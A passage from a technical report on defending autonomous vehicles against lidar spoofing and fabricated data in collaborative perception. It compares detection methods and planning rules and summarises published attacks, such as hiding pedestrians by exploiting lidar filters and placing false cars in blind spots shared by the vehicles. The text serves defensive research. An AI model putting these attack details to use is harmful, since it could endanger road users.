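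## Cross-checking with other sensors and other vehicles

An attack usually deceives one sensor or corrupts the messages from one vehicle. A different kind of sensor on the same vehicle, or another vehicle, should show that the false obstacle's location is empty if it has a clear view. If its view is blocked, its failure to detect an obstacle is no evidence that the obstacle is false, and a defence that overlooks this will delete real obstacles.

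### Two maps of the same street

Suppose vehicle A is driving towards vehicle B when a laser puts a false wall into A's lidar data. B's lidar is unaffected. The table compares four cells in their maps.

| Cell | A's map | B's map | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the false wall | Occupied | Free | Conflict, so possibly false |
| Empty road behind the false wall | Unknown | Free | Free |
| Pedestrian behind the false wall | Unknown | Occupied | Occupied |
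| Parked van that a bus hides from B | Occupied | Unknown | Occupied, on A's evidence alone |

Only the false wall produces a conflict. If the attacker had placed the wall where the bus blocks B's view, its cells would look exactly like the van's.

The vehicles have to compare their maps before combining them, because adding the maps' log-odds hides the disagreement without resolving it. With the OctoMap values, three false returns give A's cell log-odds of 2.54, and three of B's beams passing through the cell subtract 1.22. The total is about 1.3, an occupancy probability of 0.79, so the combined map still shows an obstacle.

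### Cameras, radar and thermal cameras

A false wall made of laser pulses exists only in the lidar data, so a camera facing the same way would show an empty road. A picture on the road surface causes a false detection in the camera data, but the lidar measures flat ground. A false vehicle created by a mirror is harder to detect, because a camera facing the mirror receives the same reflection as the lidar and may also show the vehicle.

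A camera measures direction precisely but distance poorly, and it works poorly in darkness and glare. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog, but it is imprecise about direction. Driving software often discards radar echoes from stationary objects because bridges and road signs produce so many of them. A lack of radar detections is therefore weak evidence that a stationary wall isn't there. A thermal camera can confirm a pedestrian at night, but it may not show a concrete block at the same temperature as the road.

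When sensors disagree about an obstacle, the software needs a rule for deciding whether to keep it. Suppose lidar misses 2% of real obstacles, a camera 5% and radar 10%, and that these misses are independent.

| Sensors that must detect an obstacle | Real obstacles lost | Sensors an attacker must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.01% | 1 |
| Any two | 0.8% | 2 |
| All three | 16% | 3 |

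Requiring two sensors to agree looks like a good compromise, but rain or distance can make several sensors miss the same object, which would raise the losses under the first two rules. The rule also has to exclude any sensor without a clear view, or a pedestrian whom only the lidar can detect would never be confirmed. Many systems combine sensor data with a neural network instead of a fixed rule, which makes it hard to predict which sensor the system will follow when they disagree.

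Early lidar attacks that put a false car on an empty stretch of road failed against software that also used a camera. In 2022, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* showed that an attacker could get around this by placing false lidar points in front of a real car or behind it. A car in a camera image could lie anywhere within a cone that widens with distance from the lens, so if the false points are inside that cone, the camera and the lidar both indicate a car in the same direction. All eight detectors in the study were vulnerable, including those that combined camera and lidar data.

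A stricter check could compare apparent size with distance. If the real car is 35 metres away and the false points are at 20 metres, a car at the false position should look 1.75 times as wide in the image as the real one. The check would be less reliable for partly hidden cars and vehicles of unusual size.

Camera checks can also raise many false alarms. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* tested LIFE, an existing method that matches objects in the lidar data with objects in the camera image. LIFE detected about 80% of the fabricated data but had a false alarm rate of 26%, partly because both sensors' detections are often inaccurate for distant objects. The software may also fail to use a second sensor to correct the first, as the stereo-depth attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed for a system that included lidar.

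### Fabricated data from another vehicle

Vehicles in collaborative perception can share raw point clouds, features or finished detections. Features are the intermediate numbers that a detector's neural network calculates from sensor data. Encryption and digital signatures keep outsiders from altering the messages, but they don't help if the attacker controls a participating vehicle, because the attacker can change the data before the vehicle signs it with its valid keys.

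*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* simulated such an attacker in 300 scenarios with false objects and 300 with hidden ones. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, one of them compromised, and the target was within 30 metres of the victim. When vehicles shared point clouds, the attacker calculated which laser beams would have hit the false object and moved their returns to its surface. When they shared features, the attacker used knowledge of the shared neural network to find changes to the features that produced a detection. In both cases, the attacker prepared the data one scan ahead, so the messages arrived on time.

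| Data shared | Succeeded in creating a false object | Succeeded in hiding a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Point clouds | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When vehicles share only finished detections, an attacker will find it very easy to add false objects but very hard to hide real ones, because a single detection from another vehicle keeps a real object on the list. The success rates for false objects are somewhat inflated, because the test counted as a success any detection that overlapped the intended location at all.

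For more realistic tests, the researchers recorded data from three cars with lidar and radio equipment at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing in Michigan. They then applied the attacks to the recordings and ran the driving software Apollo on the altered data.

In one scenario, the victim was turning right and the attacker's car was stationary on another road more than 30 metres away. When the cars shared point clouds, the attacker was too far away to place a false car directly in front of the victim, so it fabricated a moving car whose path crossed the victim's. The detector reported the false car in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way. When the cars shared features, the attacker could place an obstacle directly in front of the victim, and the detector reported it in 92% of frames.

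In another scenario, the attacker hid a real car approaching from behind as the victim pulled out of a parking space. With shared point clouds, the car reappeared in the last 5 of 50 frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision.

### Collaborative Anomaly Detection

The same researchers developed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which vehicles share simple occupancy maps as well as their usual data. It works in six steps:

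1. Each vehicle uses a stored road map to discard lidar points that lie off the road. It also removes points on the ground and groups the rest into objects.
2. It marks the outline of each object as occupied. It then divides its surroundings into sectors and marks each sector as free out to the nearest point above the ground. Everything else is unknown, including everything more than about 50 metres away.
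3. It estimates how each object is moving and sends this information with the map. A map takes up about 10 kilobytes.
4. The receiving vehicle shifts the objects in each map to where they should be at the time of its own latest scan.
5. It looks for areas that one map marks as occupied and another as free. It leaves these conflicts out of the merged map, except that it always keeps the contents of its own map.
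6. It compares the merged map with the objects that collaborative perception has detected.

The last step looks for two kinds of error:

**possible false object = detected box ∩ free area**

**possible hidden object = occupied area − all detected boxes**

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two areas. CAD ignores overlaps below a set size because small measurement errors produce many of them.

A compromised vehicle can send a map that agrees with the other vehicles' maps, so comparing the maps with one another isn't enough. But the attack only works if the false object appears among the detections. If an uncompromised vehicle has marked that object's location as free, the final comparison will reveal the false object.

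CAD's headline detection rate was 91.5%, with a false positive rate below 3%, but the rates for individual targeted attacks were lower, between 81% and 84%. The victim's own map alone exposed 70% to 78% of false objects, including the detector's ordinary mistakes. Adding the other vehicles' maps raised this to between 80% and 85%.

CAD performed worse on small objects. It detected 78% of false pedestrians, with a false positive rate of 14.5%. Because a pedestrian covers so little ground, CAD must react to small overlaps, and some of these are caused by measurement error.

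Deleting every object that CAD flagged would be dangerous, because most of these false alarms came from real objects that the detector had drawn an inaccurate box around. But more than 80% of the false alarms were over 60 metres from any uncompromised vehicle, so the software would usually have time to check again.

On the Mcity recordings, CAD warned at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. In the right-turn scenario, the false car was in the victim's blind spot, but the third car had a view of that area and exposed the false car when it was 15 metres from the victim. The whole process took 92 milliseconds, just within the time of one scan.

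CAD detects a conflict but often can't tell which vehicle caused it. An attacker could exploit this by marking a real pedestrian's position as free. If the victim's own sensors can't detect the pedestrian, the conflict removes the pedestrian from the merged map, even though another vehicle has measured them correctly. The pedestrian may still be on the list of detections, but if the attacker hides them there too, CAD can no longer warn of it.

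### Keeping only the area that both vehicles consider unsafe

An earlier method deals with a different attacker, who fires a laser at a single vehicle while neighbouring vehicles' data remain correct. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that only one attack happens at a time, because existing equipment can aim at only one lidar.

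Each vehicle marks an unsafe area that contains every detected object and the ground hidden behind it. The victim then keeps only the part that both vehicles have marked:

**unsafe area = A's unsafe area ∩ B's unsafe area**

This removes a false obstacle if B has a clear view of the place. It should never remove a real one within range of both lidars, because each vehicle either detects the obstacle or the obstacle is in an area hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues proved this mathematically, with a small buffer around each area for measurement errors and the gaps between laser beams. The proof also covers attacks that use false points to hide a real obstacle, because the false points create a hidden area of their own.

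The vehicle's controller then steers around the remaining area. It plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. At each step, it must satisfy this condition:

**margin at the next step ≥ (1 − *γ*) × margin now**

The margin measures how far the vehicle is outside the unsafe area. If *γ* is 0.2, the vehicle must keep at least 80% of its margin at each step, so it can approach the area but not enter it.

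In a simulation with two vehicles 20 metres apart, an attack placed a false cylinder 8 metres in front of one of them. The other vehicle's scan contained nothing there, so the method removed the cylinder. When false points hid a real pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the unsafe area still included the pedestrian's position. In a separate test, the controller steered a simulated car around an unsafe area. These are single demonstrations, so they don't establish detection or false removal rates.

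The guarantee no longer holds if the neighbour sends false data. A compromised neighbour could mark a pedestrian's position as clear, and the method would remove the pedestrian from the unsafe area. Keeping every area that either vehicle marks as unsafe would prevent this, but would let a compromised vehicle add false obstacles. No fixed rule for combining two maps solves both problems, because it is impossible to tell from two conflicting reports alone which one is false.

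### Trust that changes with experience

With more than two observers, software can learn over time which ones to trust. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a central computer that combines data from vehicles and fixed roadside sensors and estimates how much to trust each observer and each reported object.

MATE, short for Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, stores each trust estimate as two numbers. One, *α*, counts supporting evidence and the other, *β*, counts opposing evidence:

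**trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)**

An observer that reports an object adds its own trust to the object's *α*, while one that should have detected the object but didn't adds its trust to the object's *β*. Reports from distrusted observers therefore count for little. An observer without a view of the place adds nothing to either value.

Suppose a new object starts with *α* = *β* = 1, and three vehicles each have a trust of 0.8. One reports the object, while the other two have a clear view and don't:

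***α* = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8**

***β* = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6**

**trust = 1.8 / 4.4 = 0.41**

MATE can give opposing evidence extra weight so that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. If opposing evidence counts three times as much, the object's trust falls to 0.24 in one update. The vehicle that reported the object then loses trust too, so its later reports count for less. Between updates, trust can drift back towards its starting value, because a vehicle that behaved well in the past may have been compromised since.

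The computer flags objects with low trust and can keep tracking them instead of deleting them. It also gives distrusted vehicles less influence over the estimated positions of real objects, which helps if an attacker gradually shifts an object's position.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at simulated junctions with four observers. They scored the results with a standard tracking error that combines missing objects, false objects and wrong positions. When one observer reported stationary false objects, MATE removed 94% of the error the attack had added. When two of the four reported false objects that moved at random, the average reduction was 76%. In a third test, one observer failed to report two real objects. The combined map was largely unaffected because the other observers still reported those objects, but MATE still identified the compromised observer.

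The two compromised observers did not coordinate. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that several observers reporting the same false object would be harder to expose, unless the system already strongly trusted the observers that contradicted them.

### Which places could each sensor detect?

MATE treats a missing detection as evidence against an object only if the observer had a clear view of the object's reported location. A mistake about the view can therefore make a real object look false. In the earlier example, suppose the object is a real pedestrian and parked vans block the other two vehicles' views. If MATE correctly marks those views as blocked, the pedestrian's trust after one report is 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. If it wrongly marks both as clear, the trust is 0.24, the same as for the false object.

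An attacker can cause this mistake by injecting lidar points. In *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tested methods that estimate a sensor's field of view (the area it can observe) from a point cloud. One method, ray tracing, takes the farthest point in each direction as the edge of the view. Another draws a close-fitting outline around all the points. With either method, a false point behind a van makes the hidden ground there look visible.

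Only 100 to 150 false points reduced the precision of these methods by 18% to 60%. Precision is the share of the area marked as visible that is actually visible. The points don't have to form any particular shape, so even a lidar with randomised timing may be vulnerable. CAD should be less affected because it marks space as free only up to the nearest point in each direction, so an extra point usually shrinks the free area.

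Hallyburton and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the field of view from a top-down image of the points. The training data included attacked scans, so the network could learn to ignore false points. On attacked nuScenes scans, its precision was 0.93, and it correctly identified 77% of the visible area. A network trained and tested on clean scans had almost the same precision and identified 84%.

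Marking visible ground as hidden is a fairly safe error. The software loses a chance to expose a false obstacle, but it doesn't treat a missing detection as evidence against a real one. One network trained on data from a small indoor robot identified only 55% of the visible area in attacked road scans, with a precision of 0.97. It would seldom contradict a real obstacle, but it would miss many chances to expose a false one.

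Another version can warn of attacks that were not in its training data. It runs the network several times, switching off random parts each time, and measures how much the results differ. A network trained only on clean scans gave much less consistent results under attack. The vehicle could then give less weight to that sensor's missing detections.

### Attacks in shared blind spots

Even a perfect estimate of each vehicle's view leaves places that no vehicle can check. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents MVIG, an attack that looks for these places. The attacker must control one participating vehicle and have access to the shared neural network. CAD makes the search easier, because the maps that vehicles exchange for protection show exactly which areas each one can't observe. With other defences,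 the attacker estimates those areas from the shared features.

MVIG represents the vehicles as a graph in which each connection measures how closely two vehicles' maps agree. A neural network uses several past graphs to predict where a false object is least likely to cause a conflict. The attack can then move the object plausibly and stop when the risk of detection rises.

Tao and colleagues tested the attack in simulation against CAD and three other defences. ROBOSAC compares detections from random groups of vehicles and looks for a consistent result. CP-Guard works similarly but does not need to assume how many vehicles are compromised. GCP checks whether objects are consistent in space and over time. The table shows how often each defence stopped false objects created by MVIG and by the earlier attack on shared data.

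| Defence | Earlier attack stopped | MVIG stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| CP-Guard | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| GCP | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| CAD | 83.5% | 32.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 62% in defence success, is the relative drop for CAD. The other three defences already failed against most small, targeted false objects, and MVIG made little difference to them. All four defences stopped an older attack that filled the scene with errors, so success against crude attacks does not reliably predict how well a defence handles a single false car.

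The uncompromised vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the space within 30 metres of the victim, leaving roughly 120 of about 2,800 square metres uncovered. CAD's developers had expected blind spots to matter little because coverage was so high, but a false car affects only about 10 square metres. Although some of the uncovered space will be off the road or in strips too narrow for a car, the attacker needs only one suitable place.

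Longer attacks were easier to detect. CAD stopped 63% of false objects that persisted for three frames, which makes the attack less useful against planning software that ignores very brief detections. CAD also stopped 40% of attacks when the attacker's search area was 15 metres across, but only 15% when it was 50 metres across. False objects close to the victim, which are the most likely to cause hard braking, are therefore harder to conceal.

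CAD stopped 15% of the attacks with one uncompromised vehicle, 32% with two, and still only 36% with three. Vehicles travelling close together often have the same blind spots, so an extra vehicle is most useful if it approaches from a different direction.

Tao and colleagues suggest adding noise to the shared maps or features to hide the blind spots, or randomly changing what the vehicles share. They didn't test either idea, but when the attacker's estimate of the occupancy maps was wrong in 30% of cases, CAD stopped 52% of the attacks. Noise would make the maps less useful to the vehicles that rely on them, and CAD needs accurate maps to detect small conflicts.

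### Collusion, position errors and delay

A second compromised vehicle lowered CAD's detection rate by about 5 percentage points on average, mainly because fewer reliable maps covered the scene. The loss could be larger if the attackers chose their positions carefully. CAD can try to identify the attackers by majority vote, but this works only if most vehicles are uncompromised. Even then, only a minority of the vehicles may have a clear view of a particular place.

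Cross-checking also depends on every vehicle placing its observations in the same coordinates. In one CAD test, each vehicle's position was off by up to 20 centimetres and its heading by up to 0.2 degrees. At 50 metres, the heading error can move an object by another 17 centimetres. The detection rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, because the method ignores small overlaps.

An attack on the position estimate could do much more damage. If D-SLAMSpoof shifted a vehicle's estimated position by 3 metres, neighbouring vehicles would find conflicts throughout its map, and a system like MATE might treat the vehicle as untrustworthy even though its detections were correct. Hallyburton and Pajic list false position reports as a threat but test only attacks on detections.

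Delay creates similar conflicts around moving objects. According to Tao and colleagues, messages between vehicles typically take 20 to 100 milliseconds. In 100 milliseconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres, so an old map shows it in a place that a newer map marks as free. In a test where half of all scans arrived 100 milliseconds late, CAD's detection rate was 35% without correcting for movement. Shifting the objects forward raised the rate to 60%, compared with about 80% when the scans were on time. A vehicle that brakes or turns suddenly is harder to correct for, because its earlier movement no longer predicts its position.

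Often no second observer is available. If one vehicle in ten shares its map and three nearby vehicles have a clear view of an obstacle, the chance that at least one of them shares its map is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Roadside sensors could improve coverage at busy junctions, especially if mounted high enough to see over parked vehicles. Elsewhere, the vehicle has only its own sensors, and if they share a blind spot or error, cross-checking them can't distinguish a false obstacle from a real one.

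## Deciding when to remove an obstacle and when to slow down

A vehicle sometimes has to act without confirming whether a suspicious obstacle is real. It may stop unnecessarily if it keeps the obstacle in its map, but deleting a real one could lead it to hit someone. The choice depends on the test's detection rate, how much worse a collision is than a stop, and how rare false obstacles are.

### What each mistake costs

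Let P(real) be the probability that the obstacle exists and P(false) the probability that it doesn't. Deleting it makes sense only if:

**P(real) × cost of a collision < P(false) × cost of an unnecessary stop**

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the vehicle should remove an obstacle only when P(real) is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A vehicle that is 99% sure an obstacle is false should therefore keep it. The expected harm from removing it equals that of about ten unnecessary stops, while the expected harm from keeping it is slightly less than that of one.

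The ratio of 1,000 is an assumption, and the right value varies with traffic. On a busy motorway, perhaps one hard stop in 50 leads to a rear-end collision half as severe as hitting the obstacle. A stop then does about 1% as much harm, on average, as hitting the obstacle, so the limit for deletion rises to about 1%. On an empty street, a stop only delays the car by a few seconds, so the limit is much lower.

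The rule also needs an accurate probability, which vehicles rarely have. Log-odds in an occupancy grid overstate the evidence when many false returns share one cause. A detector's confidence score isn't reliable under attack either. In the ATLAS tests by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, for most detectors and attack settings, at least 20% of the false vehicles reported had a confidence score above 0.7.

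### Why most flagged obstacles are real

Assume that one obstacle in 100,000 is false, and that a test flags 90% of false obstacles and 3% of real ones. These rates are close to the headline figures for Collaborative Anomaly Detection. Among 100,000 obstacles, the test gives these results on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False obstacles (1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Real obstacles (99,999) | 3,000 | 96,999 |

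Of the roughly 3,001 obstacles the test flags, 0.9 are false (0.03%), so a vehicle that deleted every flagged obstacle would remove more than 3,000 real ones for each false one.

A flag multiplies the odds that an obstacle is false by 90%/3%, or 30. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, and the decision rule requires 1,000 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply them by 100 million. If the tests are independent, their factors multiply, so six tests of this quality would all have to flag the same obstacle.

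Few vehicles have six tests that fail for different reasons. A half-hidden cyclist returns few points, which could make both a density test and a learned test wrongly flag it as false. If a second test flags every real object that the first one flags, its agreement is no further evidence that an obstacle is false.

Local context can help more than another test because it changes the starting odds. If the lidar's raw signal shows identical pulses arriving from one direction, and half of the new obstacles there are false during such an event, the odds that one is false start at 1 to 1. Two flags raise them to 900 to 1, just short of the requirement, and a third flag exceeds it. MirrorGuard's precision of 98.3% also depends on context, since every recording in its test contained a mirror.

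A warning is a reason to doubt only the obstacles detected in the place and time it covers. If the software required less evidence to remove obstacles across the whole scan, it would be more likely to delete real pedestrians in other directions. An attacker might even trigger the warning beside a real pedestrian to get that pedestrian deleted.

### How attackers use filters to hide real obstacles

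Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed in *You Can't See Me*, presented in August 2023, that an attacker can use an ordinary lidar filter to hide an obstacle from the vehicle. Lidar software automatically discards returns from very close to the sensor. The attack replaced the obstacle's genuine echoes with false returns that this filter then deleted, so neither reached the detector.

The attacker needed a line of sight and knowledge of the lidar model, but no access to the detector. In an outdoor test, a pedestrian walking 4 metres in front of a stationary lidar disappeared completely. With the lidar on a car moving at about 5 km/h, the attack removed at least 90% of a traffic cone's returns in 92.7% of cases. All the physical tests used the older VLP-16 lidar.

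In simulation, Apollo accelerated towards hidden obstacles and hit them, even when an obstacle was in the affected area for only 40% of the drive. The simulation assumed that every return in that area disappeared.

Adding a camera didn't reliably help. Autoware's combined system normally detected 63% of the test pedestrians, but it detected none once the attack had removed most of their lidar returns. The system matched an object between the two sensors only if their detections overlapped by at least half, so it missed any pedestrian the lidar didn't detect.

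CARLO, the defence that deletes suspiciously sparse objects, made it easier to hide a pedestrian. The attack had to remove a sector 3.34 degrees wide on average to hide a pedestrian from the detector alone, but 2.7 degrees was enough when CARLO was running. The detector sometimes still recognised a person from the few remaining returns, but CARLO classified the object as a sparse fake and deleted the detection.

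Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed a test for the gap that the attack leaves. It raises an alarm if a scan has no returns across more than one degree. The test caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and wrongly flagged 0.02% of about 7,480 ordinary scans, which at ten scans a second would mean a false alarm roughly every eight minutes. It took 7.9 milliseconds per scan. A vehicle could respond by marking the gap as unknown, without deleting anything. The test can't detect attacks that add points instead of leaving a gap.

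Later attacks work on more sensors. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes a method using rapid laser pulses that no longer has to synchronise with the sensor, so it also affects newer lidars. Sato and colleagues used a related method in their road tests at 60 km/h. Zhang, Panse and colleagues also cite work in which the sensor's own denoising helped hide real vehicles. In *PhantomLiDAR*, electromagnetic interference erased every return from a VLP-16 when the source was within 1.5 metres, and could still hide a car at 5.5 metres.

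An attacker can try to exploit any rule that deletes data automatically. A safer filter would record the direction and time of each deletion and mark the affected cells as unknown.

### Responses between deletion and full braking

A vehicle can also slow down and collect more sensor data. To compare this with the other two options, we can assign a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary full stop, 1,000 to a collision, and 0.1 to slowing for a false obstacle. If the obstacle is real, slowing leaves less room to stop than full braking does. If we assume that this leads to a collision in one case in 500, the average penalty for slowing for a real obstacle is 2.

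| P(real) | Delete | Slow down | Brake fully | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.05 | 0.50 | Brake fully |
| 1% | 10 | 0.12 | 0.99 | Slow down |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Slow down |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Delete |

If the probability that the obstacle is real is 0.05%, the earlier rule would allow deletion, but slowing down has an even lower expected loss. With these numbers, the limit for deletion falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. The limit falls further as the loss from slowing down decreases.

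Slowing early also gives the vehicle more time before it must brake hard. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second with a suspicious obstacle 30 metres ahead could slow at 1 m/s² for two seconds while it collects 20 more lidar scans. It would then be 12 metres away and need to brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop. If it held its speed for those two seconds, it would collect the same number of scans but need to brake at 5 m/s².

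Waiting without slowing down can be dangerous. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called action suppression, which Uber's engineers had added to prevent extreme reactions to false alarms. It delayed planned braking for one second while alerting the safety driver. At the start of that second, the car could still have braked to soften the impact.

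The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h), or about 17 metres per second, just before the impact. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to more than the delay. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

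A planner can prepare for both possibilities at once. The one in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) works out a separate plan for each scenario, for example one in which the obstacle exists and one in which it doesn't. All the plans share the same first second, and the planner minimises their average cost:

**expected cost = Σ P(scenario) × cost of the plan for that scenario**

The probabilities affect only the cost function. Each plan must avoid the obstacles in its own scenario, however unlikely that scenario is, so the first second, which all the plans share, must keep every plan feasible. In one example, a car travelled at 48 km/h towards three pedestrians, each with a 15% chance of crossing, which left a 61% chance (0.85³) that none would cross. The car braked gently but could still stop if someone crossed, whereas a planner that assumed the nearest pedestrian would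 cross braked much harder.

A second simulation is closer to the problem of false obstacles. A car drove for 30 minutes past about 900 possible obstacles, most of which the detector had reported by mistake. The cost in the table combines acceleration, distance from the lane centre and departures from the desired speed.

| Planner | Cost, 75% false | Cost, 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every obstacle as real | 1.79 | 0.95 |
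| Plans for each scenario | 1.21 | 0.56 |
| Knows in advance which are real | 1.01 | 0.35 |

Planning for each scenario removed 74% of the avoidable cost in the first case and 65% in the second, and the car avoided every real obstacle. Planning took 37 to 49 milliseconds, fast enough for ten plans a second.

The simulated detector became more reliable as the car approached, and it always determined whether the obstacle was real before the car reached it. In an attack, a false obstacle may still look real up close, and the car will then stop or swerve for it. The method does give some protection when a real pedestrian is wrongly flagged as possibly false, because the car keeps enough room to stop as long as one of the scenarios includes the pedestrian.

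Mapping software can give suspicious returns less weight in the occupancy grid. In the earlier OctoMap example, three returns raised a cell's probability to 0.93, and it took seven beams passing through the cell to clear it. If each suspicious return counted as a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.7, three returns would raise the cell to only 0.65, and two beams would clear it. This helps only if the planner uses the probabilities, because a planner that treats every cell above 0.5 as blocked would still stop. Real objects that some beams pass through, such as fences, would also disappear from the map sooner if their returns were classed as suspicious.

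Moving sideways gives the sensors another view and can make a mirror image disappear. If the next lane is clear, changing lanes can also let the vehicle avoid the obstacle without deciding whether it exists. The vehicle should check that lane with sensors it has no reason to doubt, because an attacker may want it to move there.

Remote help suits a vehicle that has already slowed or stopped. The system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) uses uncertainty about what an object is to help decide when to ask for cloud assistance. It handles uncertainty about an object's position separately, by enlarging the obstacle to cover its likely positions at a set safety level. This protects against errors in a real obstacle's estimated position, but it makes a false obstacle block more of the road. Remote operators can also make mistakes, as happened with the Waymo vehicle stuck near traffic cones.

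### Does tolerance to noise help against an attack?

Some planners are built to work with unreliable maps. In February 2026, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ONRAP*, described one that adds a cost for driving near occupied cells instead of forbidding it. With their simulation settings, the cost is:

**cost of an occupied cell = 100 × exp(−*d*² / 2)**

Here *d* is the sideways distance in metres between the path and the cell. If noise shifts a cell by 30 centimetres, the cost changes gradually, whereas a planner with a strict rule might suddenly treat the path as blocked.

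Tariq and colleagues tested the planner in 100 random scenes with position errors of up to 0.3 metres in both the map and the route. It kept more than half a vehicle's width from every obstacle in 88 scenes. A* did so in 37, and RRT, which searches by growing a tree of random paths, did so in 22. A small model car completed indoor laps around stationary obstacles with errors of about half a metre, but it failed in some tests with moving obstacles.

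These errors mostly moved obstacles that were really there. A false obstacle is a different problem, as the cost formula shows. The planner also charges the square of the distance from its reference route, so if a single false cell lies on that route, the cheapest path passes it at *y* metres, where *y* minimises:

***y*² + 100 × exp(−*y*² / 2)**

Ignoring the steering penalty, the minimum is at about 2.8 metres, so one false cell can move the path by most of a lane's width. If a false wall fills the whole lane, moving slightly sideways barely lowers the penalty, and the path may go straight through the wall. Tariq and colleagues don't guarantee that the path avoids collisions. They leave safe stopping distances to a separate speed planner, which would still have to deal with the wall.

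*G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) tackles isolated errors more directly. Its planner predicts occupancy for the next three seconds on a grid of 25-centimetre cells. The vehicle's footprint covers about 190 cells, and the planner uses the average of the 15 highest values among them as the penalty for being there. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones when some cells have a value of 1 and the rest are 0.

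| Cells with a value of 1 | Average of all cells | Highest cell | Average of top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |

On a set of difficult simulated drives, the top-15 rule scored 80.05, compared with 77.07 for the average and 76.84 for the highest cell. The rule reduces the effect of a single wrong cell by more than 90%, but it reduces the effect of a real bollard that fills one cell just as much. And because 15 cells cover less than one square metre, a false obstacle of that size still has its full effect.

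Yu and colleagues also found that a planner can be too cautious. When they removed the term that rewards progress from the planner's objective, the car braked more readily and other vehicles hit it from behind more often. The other vehicles in that simulation couldn't react, which probably exaggerated the problem.

Neither planner was tested against an attack. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) tested its robot controller with false detections, but only at random places. Even these sometimes pushed the controller's safety measure below zero.

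Random errors can be a very poor guide to deliberate ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the camera network of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, by changing the part of the image that showed the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, random noise shifted its estimated distance by 0.30 metres on average, while the strongest deliberately designed change shifted it by 34.45 metres.

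Their results also show that a filter can do more harm than the noise it is meant to remove. With random noise alone, the average error at 60 to 80 metres was 0.14 metres. Randomly resizing and padding the image, a common defence, changed it to 24.18 metres in the opposite direction. The same defence cut the largest close-range error from 34.45 to 5.04 metres, so it would look like a clear improvement in a test limited to close-range attacks.

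Tolerance to noise should help against scattered false returns, such as those from a lidar with randomised timing. These tests provide no evidence that it helps against a coherent false obstacle, and the cost formulas of both planners suggest that it doesn't.

### Planning with a map that may be false

Ivanov and Campbell (2018) took a stricter approach in *Secure Minimum Time Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty*. Their robot receives a map from a server that an attacker may control, but it can trust its own sensors. The robot must avoid obstacles that the attacker has removed from the map.

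They defined a reactive set, which contains all the space the robot might need for an emergency manoeuvre. For a robot moving in a straight line, this is its stopping distance. At every moment, the plan must satisfy two conditions:

**reactive set ⊂ space the robot's sensors have already observed**

**reactive set ∩ known obstacles = nothing**

The symbol ⊂ means that the first area lies entirely inside the second. Ivanov and Campbell proved that if both conditions hold, the robot can avoid any stationary obstacle missing from the map. In practice, the robot takes a wider path around a blind corner so that it sees what is behind the corner in time to react.

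False obstacles receive much less attention. Ivanov and Campbell call free space wrongly marked as occupied "inconsequential in terms of safety", which is reasonable for a robot alone in a room but not for a car with traffic behind it. They also assume that the false map still contains a route to the goal, so their work doesn't cover an attacker who blocks the whole road with false obstacles.

The first condition could nevertheless make deletion safer. If a vehicle removes a suspicious obstacle but marks its cells as unobserved, it must approach slowly enough to stop before reaching them. With braking of 4 m/s² and no reaction time, the speed limit is 12.6 m/s at 20 metres and 6.3 m/s at 5 metres. The vehicle slows steadily and passes only after a sensor it trusts has found the space empty. An attack on the sensors invalidates the original proof, so the sensor that clears the space should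 be one the attack is unlikely to affect.

### What a sound test reports

A removal rate alone says little about safety, because a filter that deleted everything would score 100%. A useful test would report at least the following, with the attack on and off:

| Measure | Detail needed |
|---|---|
| False obstacles removed | Whole obstacles as well as returns or cells, since a few remaining cells can block a lane |
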